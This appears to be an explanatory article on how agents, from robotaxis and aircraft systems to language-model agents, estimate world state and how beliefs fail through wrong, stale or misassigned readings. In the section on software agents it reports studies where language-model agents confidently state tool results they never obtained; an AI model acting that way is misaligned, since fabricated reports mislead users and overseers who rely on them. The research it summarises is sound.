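# World-state estimation and tracking errors in deployed AI agents

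## How an agent estimates the state of the world

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes its surroundings, chooses an action and carries it out. Examples include a robotaxi and a program built on a language model that edits files or issues refunds. Neither has direct access to the state of the world, so it must infer that state from sensor readings or text, which engineers call state estimation. The estimate can be wrong while everything else in the system works. *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains* (Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra, 1998) begins with a robot finding its way around an office building, whose sensors sometimes make a corridor look like a corner. If the robot mistakes a corridor for a corner and turns, it will drive at a wall even though its motors and route planning are working correctly.

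The state is the set of facts about the world that matter to the agent's next action, whether or not the agent has recorded them. For the office robot, the state is its true position in the building. An observation is what a sensor, tool call or screen capture reports about the state at one moment, such as the robot's sensor reading of "corner". The belief is the agent's estimate of the state, ideally with a probability for each possibility. Calling this estimate a belief does not imply that the agent has a mind. An entity is a particular thing that observations can be about, such as a pedestrian, a file or an account. A track is the stored history and current estimate for one entity.

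These pieces form a loop. Suppose a robotaxi is following a cyclist. Its laser scanner picks up a cluster of reflections, and the software reports an object 23 m ahead. The software then determines whether the object is the cyclist it was already tracking, something new, or a false detection. This step is called data association. If the object is the cyclist, the software updates its belief by combining the new reading with the existing track. It also predicts where the cyclist will be at the next reading. The car chooses its speed based on the belief, its movement changes the scene, and the loop starts again.

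Most working systems estimate the state of the world by combining prediction with sensing, and how to calculate that combination is the core of the subject. Neither works well alone. Poole and Mackworth's textbook *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* describes a robot that works out its position purely from its own commands, a method called dead reckoning. A wheel slips or is not exactly the right diameter, and the small errors add up until the position estimate is useless. Sensing alone is not much better, because single readings are noisy and ambiguous.

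### Updating a belief with Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule, a result of elementary probability, tells an agent how far one observation should move its belief. For an obstacle on the road it reads:

P(obstacle | detection) = P(detection | obstacle) × P(obstacle) / P(detection)

If an obstacle is present at a given spot on the road 10% of the time, the prior, or probability before looking, is 0.1. The sensor detects a real obstacle with probability 0.9 and misses it with probability 0.1. When the road is empty, it gives a false alarm with probability 0.05. The probability that an obstacle is present and detected is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09, and the probability that the road is empty and the sensor reports an obstacle is 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045. After one detection, the agent's belief that an obstacle is present is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.045) = 0.667.

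The belief after one detection is only 0.667, even though the sensor catches nine obstacles in ten, because empty road is nine times as common as an obstacle and false alarms therefore make up a third of detections. A second detection raises the belief to 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.0167) = 0.973. If the third scan shows nothing, the belief drops to about 0.79, not to zero, because the sensor misses one real obstacle in ten.

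The step from 0.667 to 0.973 is valid only if the two detections are independent, meaning that an error in one doesn't make an error in the other more likely. If a metal sign sends the same stray reflection to the scanner twice, the second detection adds no information and the right belief is still 0.667. The formula doesn't show when errors are related, so an engineer has to know how the sensor fails and account for it in the calculation.

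### The Kalman filter

Whether an obstacle exists is a yes-or-no matter. How far away it is takes a continuous range of values, and for those the standard tool is the Kalman filter, which Kalman (1960) introduced in *A New Approach to Linear Filtering and Prediction Problems*. The filter carries two numbers for each quantity: an estimate, and a variance, which is the expected squared error of that estimate. Welch and Bishop (1995), in *An Introduction to the Kalman Filter*, divide its work into a predict step and a correct step. For a single distance that the sensor measures directly, the correct step comes down to three lines:

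gain = predicted variance / (predicted variance + reading variance)

new estimate = prediction + gain × (reading − prediction)

new variance = (1 − gain) × predicted variance

Suppose the software predicts that the cyclist is 20 m ahead, with a variance of 4, or a typical error of about 2 m. The scanner reads 23 m, with a variance of 1. The gain is 4 / (4 + 1) = 0.8. The difference between the reading and the prediction, 3 m, is called the innovation. The filter adds 0.8 of it to the prediction, which gives 20 + 0.8 × 3 = 22.4 m. The new variance is (1 − 0.8) × 4 = 0.8, or a typical error of about 0.9 m, which is smaller than that of either the prediction or the reading.

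The gain sets how much weight the estimate gives to the reading relative to the prediction. As the variance of the reading shrinks towards zero, the gain rises towards 1 and the estimate follows the reading. If the variance of the prediction shrinks instead, the gain falls towards zero and the reading has little effect.

The filter then runs the predict step. If the gap to the cyclist is expected to close by 2 m before the next reading, the estimate drops to 20.4 m. The cyclist may brake or swerve, so the filter also adds 1 to the variance at each step, which raises it from 0.8 to 1.8. If no reading arrives, the filter can keep predicting, but each further step adds another 1, because an estimate should become less certain as it ages.

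The filter's estimates depend on the variances it is given. Welch and Bishop point out that engineers can usually measure a sensor's noise beforehand by taking sample readings. The allowance for surprises is harder to set because nobody observes the underlying process directly, so engineers often tune it until the filter performs well. Another limitation is that the formula for the new variance does not include the reading, so the filter would have reported a variance of 0.8 whether the reading was 23 m or 50 m.

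A single estimate with a variance suits only some kinds of uncertainty. The office robot described by Kaelbling and colleagues may be nearly sure that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. Averaging the two locations would put it between floors, so the agent needs a separate probability for each possibility.

### Why a belief can stand in for the whole history

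An agent does not need to keep every observation and action since it was switched on and consult them all before each move. This result comes from the theory of partially observable Markov decision processes (POMDPs), a mathematical model of acting without seeing the state. *A Survey of Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (Monahan, 1982) illustrates the model with a frog jumping between lily pads in a fog. The frog is not certain which pad it is on, but it can gather some information before it jumps.

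The model specifies a set of states and a set of actions, the probability T(s, a, s′) that action a leads from state s to state s′, the probability O(s′, a, o) of then making observation o, and a reward for each action in each state. The "Markov" in the name is an assumption, namely that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, and not on how the present state came about. Kaelbling and colleagues split the agent in two. A state estimator turns the old belief, the last action and the new observation into a new belief, and a policy turns the belief into an action. The estimator applies Bayes' rule over all the states:

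b′(s′) = O(s′, a, o) × Σₛ T(s, a, s′) b(s) / P(o | a, b)

The sum is the prediction, the factor O is the correction, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Their worked example is a row of four cells, numbered from west to east. The agent recognises the goal, cell 3, on arrival, but the other three cells look identical. A move east succeeds with probability 0.9 and otherwise takes the agent west, and a move into an end wall leaves it where it is. The agent starts with a probability of one third on each of cells 1, 2 and 4. It moves east and does not see the goal. If it had started in cell 2, it would most likely have reached the goal, so it probably started in cell 1 or 4. The new probabilities for the four cells are 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. After another move east without seeing the goal, they are 0.1, 0.164, 0 and 0.736. The agent is now fairly sure that it is at the eastern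 end, although all the cells it has seen look the same.

Two agents can reach the same belief through different histories. The past affects what happens next only through the current state, and both agents assign the same probabilities to the possible current states. Any plan therefore has the same chances of producing each later observation and reward for both agents, so a plan that is best for one is best for the other. The belief contains everything from the history that matters for predicting and planning, and statisticians call such a summary a sufficient statistic.

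According to Monahan, Shiryaev and Dynkin were the first to study the control of random processes with incomplete information about the state, and Striebel proved that the belief is all an agent needs to remember in a wide class of such problems. *Optimal Control of Markov Processes with Incomplete State Information I* (Åström, 1965) described the control problem at about the same time. *The Optimal Control of Partially Observable Markov Processes over a Finite Horizon* (Smallwood and Sondik, 1973) then showed that, with a finite number of decisions left, the best achievable payoff is a piecewise linear function of the current state probabilities, and gave an algorithm for computing it. Most problems of realistic size still can't be solved exactly.

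An agent can use its belief in place of its full history only if the belief is computed correctly from a correct model and the random disturbances are independent of one another. The modern treatment in the lecture notes *Introduction* depends critically on that independence. Dirt on a camera lens violates it because the same error recurs from frame to frame, but including the lens's condition in the state fixes the problem. The same notes contain an exercise about a machine that wears out and is inspected occasionally. Between inspections, the agent needs both the machine's condition at the last inspection and the time elapsed since, but nothing else. If it stores the condition without the date, it loses part of its belief.

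The agent also needs to keep more than its best guess. Kaelbling and colleagues note that a lost robot may do better to read a sign or ask for directions than to head for the goal, and it can judge when to do so only if it keeps track of how uncertain it is. More generally, Poole and Mackworth write that in most control problems an agent cannot first settle on the best model of the world and then choose the best action for that model.

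### The same loop in a language-model agent

Software agents built on large language models go through the same cycle, with text in place of sensor readings. Schneier and Raghavan (2025), in *Agentic AI's OODA Loop Problem*, describe it using the observe, orient, decide, act (OODA) loop that US Air Force colonel John Boyd devised for fighter pilots. They also quote Anthropic's definition, "Agents are models using tools in a loop." The model issues a command, such as a database query, and the result is added as text to the earlier text. The model then reads all of it and writes the next command.

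Deployed AI agents usually have no separate state estimator. *PABU* (Jiang et al., 2026) notes that standard agents condition their actions on the full history, so the prompt grows with each step and fills with information irrelevant to the task. If an agent reads a settings file at step 3 and changes it at step 20, both versions remain in its context, the text the model works from. The model then has to infer which version is current each time it acts.

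An agent with the full history has all the information that a belief would give it, because the belief can be computed from that history. *Belief-State Engine* (Chattopadhayay and Halder, 2026) accepts this but argues that a language model responds to the wording, order and length of the text, so two histories that justify the same belief can lead it to different actions. The paper tests a remedy in which a small separate program does the Bayesian arithmetic and shows the model only the resulting probabilities.

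The paper's clearest test is a standard puzzle called Tiger, in which a tiger is behind one of two doors. Opening the safe door gains 10 points and opening the other loses 100. Listening loses 1 point and indicates the correct side 85% of the time. Opening a door after one indication is worth 0.85 × 10 − 0.15 × 100 = −6.5 points on average. Two indications that agree raise the probability of picking the safe door to 0.97 and make opening it worth about +6.7. Given only the latest observation, OpenAI's GPT-4o opened a door at once in every run and picked the safe one in 32 of 40. The results were the same when it kept a description of its belief in ordinary language. When given the computed probabilities, it listened 1.45 times on average before opening a door and picked the safe one in 38 of 40 runs.

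The margin is six runs, and when Chattopadhayay and Halder repeated the same set-up 25 times for another comparison, the success rate was 84%. The change in behaviour, from never listening to listening, is more convincing than the change in score. On a larger task, in which the agent probed a simulated computer network with 64 possible states, the points earned did not differ clearly between the methods. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and current models may well do the calculation without help. A more lasting obstacle is that the separate program needs the transition and observation probabilities in advance, and a company's customer database, unlike a puzzle, does not come with them.

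An agent can save space by compressing its history into a summary, but Singh, Khan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agent-BRACE* that a free-form summary reduces the agent's belief to a single guess. For example, "the key is probably in the kitchen, possibly in the cellar" becomes "the key is in the kitchen". They instead trained one model to maintain a list of short claims, each labeled on a seven-step scale from "confirmed" to "unknown", and a second model to act on that list. *Belief Memory* (2026) similarly criticizes long-term memory systems for storing conclusions drawn from partial evidence, such as those about a user's preferences, as settled facts.

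In three kinds of text adventure game, the version with 3 billion parameters succeeded in 72.8% of games on average, against 58.3% for the same model trained to act directly. The gap was smaller with a 4-billion-parameter model, at 79.3% against 74.0%, and the model trained to act directly did better in the cooking game, 75.5% to 69.0%. The labels became more accurate as evidence came in. Over the course of a game, the Brier score, which measures the squared gap between stated probabilities and actual outcomes, fell from 0.40 to 0.28, where zero is perfect. These are small models in games with a few rooms, so the result shows that an agent can keep track of its uncertainty in words, but it is little evidence of how well that would work in an office.

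### Four ways a belief can fail

An agent's belief about the world can go wrong in four ways, whether it is a pair of numbers or a page of text, and fixing one kind of error often doesn't help with the others.

The reading may be wrong. If a stray reflection had made the scanner report 50 m instead of 23 m, the filter above would have estimated the cyclist's position as 44 m, with the same small variance. Similarly, when a software agent's search tool returns an empty result because the connection failed, the agent can easily conclude that the record doesn't exist.

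A reading can be accurate when the sensor takes it but wrong by the time the agent uses it. This is called staleness. If a car is closing on a cyclist at 10 m per second and its last distance reading of 23 m is half a second old, the cyclist is now 18 m away. A more precise sensor would not help. A bank balance is stale in the same way if someone else has made a withdrawal since the agent read it.

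An accurate, recent reading can also be assigned to the wrong entity. Suppose the object at 23 m was a parked van and the cyclist was at 20 m. The update then moves the cyclist's estimated position back to 22.4 m and lowers its variance, so the estimate gets worse while its reported certainty rises. A software agent makes an equivalent error when it finds two customers with the same name and records one's cancellation under the other.

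Finally, the best guess can be right while the confidence is wrong. A driving system that assigns a probability of 0.99 to a lane being empty, when the evidence supports 0.8, will often be correct but will still take risks it should not. Overconfidence also makes later errors harder to correct. If the filter had set the variance of its prediction at 0.1 instead of 4, the gain would have been 0.09, and the reading of 23 m would have moved the estimate only to 20.3 m. Trackers become overconfident when a target moves predictably for a while, and then fail to follow it when it turns. To prevent this, engineers commonly increase the variance slightly at every step. The extreme case is deleting a track. When the software drops the pedestrian from its list after several missed detections in a row, it effectively assigns a probability of zero to someone who may still be standing behind the van.

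## Wrong readings: sensor faults, missed detections and false alarms

A broken sensor can give wrong readings, but a working one can also mislead the agent if its designers did not provide for the situation it is in. The car industry covers these two problems in separate standards. ISO 26262 covers faults, such as a cracked lens or a short circuit. ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers functional insufficiencies, in which every part works as designed but the design is not good enough for the situation. For example, an intact laser scanner may pick up reflections from a cloud of steam, which the software then reports as a solid obstacle.

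A functional insufficiency can be a gap in the specification, such as a missing requirement that the car recognise a flooded road, or a limit in performance, such as a camera whose range is too short at night. The standard applies to systems whose safety depends on awareness of their surroundings, from driver assistance to full automation.

Broken sensors and sensors with functional insufficiencies need different remedies. A self-test can often find a broken sensor, which a mechanic can then replace. But a sensor with a functional insufficiency can pass every self-test, and all the other vehicles of that design have the same weakness.

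A July 2026 recall by the robotaxi company Zoox appears to be a case of this kind. On June 20, an unoccupied Zoox robotaxi came upon heavy smoke that hid an active fire scene, which nobody had cordoned off with cones. According to Zoox's filing with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), the vehicle entered the scene, then braked hard while trying to steer away, and stopped. It reversed with a remote operator's guidance. Zoox identified no injuries and no other event of this kind. The recall covered 105 vehicles, and on July 15 Zoox released new software to those in use.

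Zoox described the defect as software that, in certain situations, "may not detect and respond to heavy smoke". It listed no broken part and estimated that all 105 vehicles had the defect, as one would expect of a functional insufficiency. Zoox left the field for the cause blank and named no sensor, so the filing does not show whether the sensors did not register the smoke or the software did not treat it as a hazard.

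### The trace each fault leaves

Different faults produce different patterns in the readings. Suppose the true distance to the cyclist shrinks by 2 m between readings. The table shows what a scanner might report under six kinds of fault.

| Fault | Five readings, in metres | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| None | 23, 21, 19, 17, 15 | The true distances |
| Bias | 28, 26, 24, 22, 20 | Always 5 m too high |
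| Drift | 23, 22, 21, 20, 19 | The error grows by 1 m each time |
| Frozen value | 23, 23, 23, 23, 23 | The reading stops changing |
| Spike | 23, 21, 50, 17, 15 | One wild value, then normal readings |
| Dropout | 23, 21, none, none, 15 | Readings are missing |
| Mislabelled data | 23, 21, 8, 17, 15 | The car's speed, 8 m/s, appears as a distance |

The spike and the dropout are easy to see, but the bias is hard to spot because the readings fall smoothly at the right rate, and nothing in them shows that the cyclist is 5 m closer than reported. A Kalman filter would not help, since averaging reduces random errors but not a constant one. The filter would converge to the wrong distance and report a small variance. With the drifting sensor, the cyclist seems to approach at half the real rate, and with the frozen one, the cyclist seems to keep pace with the car. Statistical tests that compare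 each reading with the prediction catch sudden errors more easily than slow ones.

A dropout is harmless only if the software recognises it as a missing reading. If the software records the gap as a distance of zero, it will detect an obstacle touching the bumper, and if it treats the gap as empty road, it will miss any cyclist who is there.

### The detection threshold

Before the software can estimate how far away an object is, it has to decide whether an object is there. A detector typically scores each candidate on how closely it resembles a real object and reports those that score above a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces missed detections by picking up fainter objects, but it also causes more false alarms because more noise gets through. Reducing both kinds of error requires a better sensor or detector.

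Even a low false-alarm rate produces frequent false alarms when a sensor scans many times a second. A scanner that makes ten scans a second makes 36,000 an hour, so a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per scan produces 36 false alarms an hour. A car that braked hard for each one would be unusable and would probably cause a collision.

A common remedy is to require several detections in a row. If false alarms are independent, the chance of three in a row is 0.001 × 0.001 × 0.001, or one in a billion. At 36,000 scans an hour, that is about one false alarm in three years of continuous driving. The rule delays detection by two scans, or 0.2 seconds, in which a car travelling at 15 m/s covers 3 m.

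The delay is longer for objects that are hard to see. If the scanner has a 0.9 probability of detecting a clearly visible car on each scan, it needs 3.7 scans on average to get three detections in a row. If it detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only half the time, it needs an average of 14 scans for three in a row, compared with two for a single detection. The extra 12 scans take 1.2 seconds, during which the car travels 18 m. Developers have to weigh the risk this delay poses to pedestrians against the risk that braking for false alarms poses to passengers and other drivers. Uber's engineers faced the same trade-off when they suppressed emergency braking for a second in the test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

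The calculation also assumes that false detections are independent of each other. A metal sign that reflects the laser for half a second produces five false detections in a row and passes the test. If that happened once an hour, it would cause nearly 30,000 times as many false alarms as the calculation predicts.

### One sensor: the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation has some of the best-documented cases of wrong readings, because flight recorders store sensor data. Several cases involve the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wing stalls and loses lift, so automatic systems push the nose down when the reading is high.

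The 737 MAX had such a system, called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA, 2020) explains in its *Summary of the FAA's Review of the Boeing 737 MAX* that the aircraft's larger engines, mounted further forward, made the control column feel lighter near a stall than the rules allow. Boeing added MCAS to correct this by moving the horizontal stabilizer, a control surface on the tail. MCAS acted on the reading from only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.

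On October 29, 2018, Lion Air Flight 610 crashed shortly after take-off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. Mechanics had recently fitted a replacement sensor that a repair shop had miscalibrated. Its bias was 21 degrees, according to Bellamy (2019). The high reading caused MCAS to push the nose down. Each time the pilots corrected the trim with the electric switch, MCAS reset and, because the reading was still high, pushed the nose down again five seconds later. On March 10, 2019, wrong data from a single sensor activated MCAS on Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302, and all 157 people on board died.

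Comparing the two sensors would have exposed the error. Boeing's revised software does this, and MCAS no longer uses the angle-of-attack readings if they differ by more than 5.5 degrees. A bias of 21 degrees is nearly four times that limit. The comparison cannot show which sensor is wrong, but this is not necessary because the pilots can fly the aircraft without MCAS.

The aircraft was also supposed to warn pilots when the sensors disagreed, but the FAA notes that the alert worked only if the airline had chosen an optional angle-of-attack display. The nine contributing factors in Indonesia's final report, reproduced by the accident archive BAAA, include the missing alert, incorrect assumptions about how pilots would respond and a lack of guidance on MCAS. The sensor error started the sequence, but the pilots might have recovered if other parts of the system had worked better.

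Besides comparing the two sensors, Boeing limited MCAS to one activation for each period of high readings. It also capped the total distance MCAS can move the stabilizer, so that pilots can still control the aircraft with the column. These limits would help even if both sensors were wrong.

### Three sensors and a gap in the logic: Qantas Flight 72

A computer with three sensors can usually identify a faulty one by majority, but this safeguard did not prevent an accident on Qantas Flight 72 on October 7, 2008. The plane, an Airbus A330, had three angle-of-attack sensors, each connected to its own data unit. It was cruising at 37,000 feet from Singapore to Perth when one data unit began sending the flight computers data spikes marked as valid. Two minutes later, the computers pitched the nose down. The command lasted less than two seconds, but it threw almost everyone without a fastened seat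 belt against the ceiling. At least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured.

The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset* (2011), explains how the computers came to act on bad data from one unit when the other two were working. For most quantities, the computers used the median of the three values, which one wild value can hardly affect. Airbus made an exception for the angle of attack because of where the sensors were. Sensor 1 was on the left of the fuselage, and sensors 2 and 3 were close together on the right. When the aircraft slipped sideways through the air, sensors 2 and 3 could be wrong by the same amount, which would make the median wrong too.

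The computers therefore used the average of sensors 1 and 2, and compared each with the median only to catch discrepancies. If either differed too much from the median, the computers ignored the current readings and kept using the last good value for 1.2 seconds. If a sensor's value differed too much for more than one second, they rejected its data unit for the rest of the flight. This worked for sudden lasting errors, steadily growing errors and single spikes.

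The computers' check on sensor readings failed when two spikes came 1.2 seconds apart. The first spike was too short for the computers to reject the unit. When the 1.2 seconds ended, the computers used the current average once without comparing it with the median, and the second spike arrived at that moment. In the simulation that reproduced the first dive, sensor 1 gave 50.6 degrees and sensor 2 gave 2.3. The average was about 26 degrees, which the computers treated as an approaching stall. The median would have stayed close to 2.3 degrees because the other two units were working normally.

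The spikes were probably mislabelled data. ATSB concluded that the unit's processor had combined the value of one quantity with the label of another, though it could not establish what triggered this. The unit's built-in tests did not look for that kind of error. The reviews, simulations and tests during the aircraft's development had not revealed the gap in the flight computers' logic, which is known to have caused a dive only this once in over 28 million flight hours. Airbus redesigned the algorithm after the dive.

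### Sensors that fail together

Majority voting relies on sensors failing independently. Suppose each of three sensors has a one in 1,000 chance of being wrong on a given flight. If their errors are independent, the chance that at least two are wrong is about three in a million. If instead one error in ten has a cause that affects all three sensors, such as ice, the chance that a majority is wrong rises to about one in 10,000, more than 30 times higher. Adding a fourth and a fifth sensor of the same type would hardly reduce that chance.

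On November 5, 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack sensors on an Airbus A321 flying from Bilbao, Spain, stuck at 4.2 and 4.6 degrees during the climb, according to the interim report of Germany's accident investigation bureau (BFU, 2015). FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Airplanes* (2015) attributes the jam to water freezing under the sensors' vanes. The readings were plausible at first, but as the aircraft gained speed, the angle at which its stall protection acts fell below them. When the co-pilot disengaged the autopilot, the protection pushed the nose down, and the aircraft was soon descending at about 4,000 feet per minute.

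About a minute later, the computers compared the three sensors and rejected the one that was still working, because it disagreed with the other two. The captain stopped the descent at about 27,000 feet by pulling back on the sidestick, and had to keep pulling for almost an hour. Technicians on the ground suggested by text message that two sensors had frozen, and the crew switched off one of the affected data units, which disabled the protection. The aircraft landed safely with 109 people on board. A later examination of the sensors found no damage or contamination that would explain the blockage.

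The ATSB reports that when Airbus developed the A330, it considered that two sensors might be wrong in the same way, but judged a simultaneous failure of two units "extremely improbable". The certification guidance defined that term as less than once in a billion flight hours. Such an estimate depends on the assumption that no single event can disable both units.

A shared cause is easier to notice when it produces different errors. In another investigation, the ATSB found that blocked drain holes had let water build up in an airliner's airspeed probes, causing wrong measurements in all three systems at various times. The aircraft's systems detected the discrepancies and disconnected the autopilot, although the pilots did not notice the wrong airspeeds. By contrast, Airbus' *The Adverse Effects of Unrealistic Simulator Scenarios* explains that, in a simulated double failure, the system rejects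 the correct probe when the two blocked probes agree.

Sensors that work on different physical principles protect better than copies of the same sensor. Low sun can blind all of a car's cameras at once, but it does not affect radar. Different sensors can still share a power supply, clock or software, so engineers also have to look for common causes of failure outside the sensors.

### Wrong readings in software agents

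A software agent that works from screenshots can misread them. *OS-Omni* (2026), which tests agents on long tasks across desktop and mobile systems, lists misread text, labels and document content among the agents' typical failures, especially in forms and calendars. *Naive Visual Memory is Not Enough* (2026) distinguishes misunderstanding what is on the screen from choosing the right button but clicking beside it. Only the first is a wrong reading, and a clearer view of the screen may do little to prevent the second.

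Wrong readings are common among the failures researchers have examined. *AgentVQA* (2026) analyzed a sample of wrong answers from Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro. Misreading the picture, rather than misapplying the rules, caused 71% of the errors in games, and failing to locate the right element caused 78% of the errors on web pages. Gemini classified most of the errors, and people reviewed a sample of 100.

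Tool calls produce a less visible kind of wrong reading. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) uses the term "silent failure" for a call that appears to succeed but returns information that is incomplete or otherwise inadequate for the task, without adequately disclosing the limitation. A timeout or error message, by contrast, at least lets the agent see that something is missing. For example, a customer-service agent might request all open complaints and receive the first 50 of 130, with no notice that the list is incomplete. If the tool's designers set that limit, the tool is working as designed, and the failure is the software equivalent of a functional insufficiency.

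*Loud Failures, Quiet Failures* (2026) measured how often agents notice such problems by introducing faults into their tools. In 1,920 trials with six models, the agents noticed 91.3% of the failures that came with an error message, but only 58.8% of those in which the tool returned a wrong value in the correct format. Asking the agents to check the result after every call did not eliminate this difference. In 26.8% of cases, the agents also reported problems that did not exist.

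In the terms used for the scanner, the agents missed 41% of the wrong values and had a false-alarm rate of 27%. If one task in a hundred contained a wrong value, only about 2% of the agents' reports would be correct, by Bayes' rule, and an operator would soon stop reading them.

Agents respond differently to different kinds of fault. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026), between 6% and 26% of runs with a faulty tool ended with the agent confidently stating a result it had never obtained. Partial data led to the highest rates, up to 38%, while agents tended to admit failure when the tool returned an outright refusal. The fabrication usually began when the agent accepted the bad data on first reading, before it had retried anything or lost track of its goal.

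Having a second language model check tool results may not help much. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), about 71% of answers were still wrong with this check, whether the model's verdict served as advice or blocked the result. A likely reason is that a judge that sees only the returned data cannot tell what is missing from it, so the missing data can mislead both the agent and the judge.

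The paper's alternative is to check results against a relationship that must hold. For example, the number of orders that meet a condition plus the number that do not must equal the total. If a database reports 120 refunded orders, 700 that were not refunded and 1,000 in all, at least one of the figures is wrong. Like comparing two angle-of-attack sensors, this check reveals an error but does not show which reading is wrong. Repeating the call worked better for faults that cleared within one or two calls, but if a tool always cuts its results off at 50, a second call will return the same 50.

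## Old readings: delay, clock errors and facts that have changed

A correct reading becomes stale if the world changes before the agent uses it. Engineers measure how out of date an agent's information is by its age of information, which is the time since the sensor took the newest reading the agent has received. If a laser scanner scans every 0.1 s and the software takes 0.04 s to process each scan, the agent's information is 0.04 s old when a result arrives and 0.14 s old just before the next one.

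Scanning twice as often cuts the upper figure to 0.09 s, but scanning even faster can increase the delay. If scans arrive every 0.03 s and each takes 0.04 s to process, they form a queue, and each scan waits 0.01 s longer than the one before. After a minute, the newest result describes the road as it was 15 s earlier. Software that processes only the latest scan loses some readings but stays current.

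The risk of using an old reading depends on both its age and how fast the thing it describes changes. A one-second-old record of a cyclist's position can be dangerous to rely on, even though a year-old record of a bridge's location is usually fine.

Transmission and processing delay a reading by an amount the agent can measure. If the timestamp is right, the software can estimate the current state by predicting forward from the time of the reading. If the timestamp is wrong, the prediction starts from the wrong time, and nothing in the reading shows the mistake. A reading can also arrive promptly and correctly timestamped, then go out of date in storage because someone has closed a road or changed a price. Prediction rarely helps with such changes, so the agent has to take a new reading.

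### How far an object moves while the data ages

For a moving object, physics limits how wrong an old position can be. If the object has speed v and can speed up or brake at a rate of up to a, then after t seconds:

distance moved = v × t ± ½ × a × t²

The table applies this to an object moving at 13 m/s (47 km/h) whose acceleration is unknown but at most 4 m/s² in either direction.

| Age of the reading | Distance at constant speed | Uncertainty from acceleration |
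|---|---|---|
| 0.2 s | 2.6 m | ± 0.08 m |
| 0.5 s | 6.5 m | ± 0.5 m |
| 1 s | 13 m | ± 2 m |
| 2 s | 26 m | ± 8 m |

Software that ignores a 2-second delay places the object about 26 m from its actual position. Software that allows for the motion corrects for the 26 m but not for the 8 m of uncertainty from acceleration, so the object could be anywhere from 18 to 34 m beyond the point where the sensor detected it. Increasing the delay from 0.2 to 2 seconds multiplies the distance by ten but the uncertainty from acceleration by a hundred, so prediction works well for the shorter delay but poorly for the longer one.

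The correction also requires accurate timestamps. Suppose a camera's clock runs 0.05 s ahead of the laser scanner's. The two sensors will disagree by 0.65 m about the position of a car crossing the road at 13 m/s, and the software may track it as two objects. The clock error doesn't affect the measured position of a parked car, so an engineer who calibrates the sensors against stationary targets will not find it.

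### The Patriot failure at Dhahran

On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit a US Army barracks in Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, and killed 28 Americans. A Patriot air-defence battery protecting the air base there did not engage the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by the US General Accounting Office, attributes the failure to a rounding error in how the battery's computer handled time.

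The Patriot's radar first searched a wide area. When it found an object that looked like a Scud, the computer used the object's velocity and the time of the last detection to predict where it would appear next. The computer then processed only the signals from that region, called the range gate, and treated an object inside it as a confirmed Scud.

The system's clock counted tenths of a second as a whole number. To make its prediction, the computer had to convert that count into a number with a fractional part, and its registers held only 24 bits. One tenth has no exact form in binary, just as one third has none in decimals, so the conversion lost about a ten-millionth of a second for every tenth counted. Over 100 hours, or 3.6 million tenths of a second, the error grew to a third of a second.

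| Running time | Clock error | Shift of the range gate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.0034 s | 7 m |
| 8 hours | 0.0275 s | 55 m |
| 20 hours | 0.0687 s | 137 m |
| 48 hours | 0.1648 s | 330 m |
| 100 hours | 0.3433 s | 687 m |

Army officials told GAO that the Patriot could not track a Scud once the gate had shifted by 50%, which happened after about 20 hours of running. The battery at Dhahran had been running for more than 100 hours, so its gate had shifted about five times as far.

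The shift depends on the target's speed as well as the running time. The Patriot's designers built it to defend Europe against Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to 1,500 mph (about 670 m/s), and to run for only a few hours in one place. The shifts in the table are for a target moving at about 2,000 m/s. At 670 m/s, eight hours of running would have moved the gate by 18 m.

The Army's Patriot office learned of the problem on February 11, two weeks before the attack, when it received Israeli data showing that the gate shifted 20% after eight hours of running. Officials assumed that other users didn't run their systems that long, but they still wrote a correction and released it on February 16. On February 21 they warned users that "very long run times" could shift the gate, without saying how long that was. The corrected software reached Dhahran on February 26, the day after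 the attack. Restarting the system would have reset the clock to zero in 60 to 90 seconds.

The Israeli data came from external recorders that Israeli commanders had attached to their Patriots. US commanders had decided not to use the recorders because they feared this would shut the system down. Without recordings, a growing clock error is hard to notice, because the system still finds its targets, though off-centre, while the shift is small. Once the shift is large, the computer discards the signals that would show where the target is.

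### Maps and plans as stored observations

A map is a stored set of earlier observations, so a route planned from it is at least as out of date as the map data it uses. Suppose each stretch of road has a 1 in 1,000 chance per day of changing in a way that matters. A month-old map is then 97% likely to be right about any one stretch. If the changes are independent, it is only 22% likely to be right about every stretch of a 50-stretch route.

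Some road conditions, such as flooding, change too fast for any map to keep up. In 2026, Waymo, the robotaxi company owned by Alphabet, recalled its vehicles over their behaviour on flooded roads. According to NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Waymo's interim remedy was to tighten its weather restrictions and update the vehicles' maps. Maps can mark where water tends to collect, but the car still needs a current reading to detect whether a road is flooded now.

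Stored information also affects how an agent interprets a new reading. Suppose a car's software detects closure signs in 90% of closed lanes and falsely reports them in 1% of open ones. If it uses an old map to estimate the chance of a closure at one in 1,000, a single detection raises that to only 8%. If it uses a current schedule of roadworks to estimate the chance at 50%, the same detection raises it to 99%. Based on the old map, the car has good reason to treat the detection as a false alarm.

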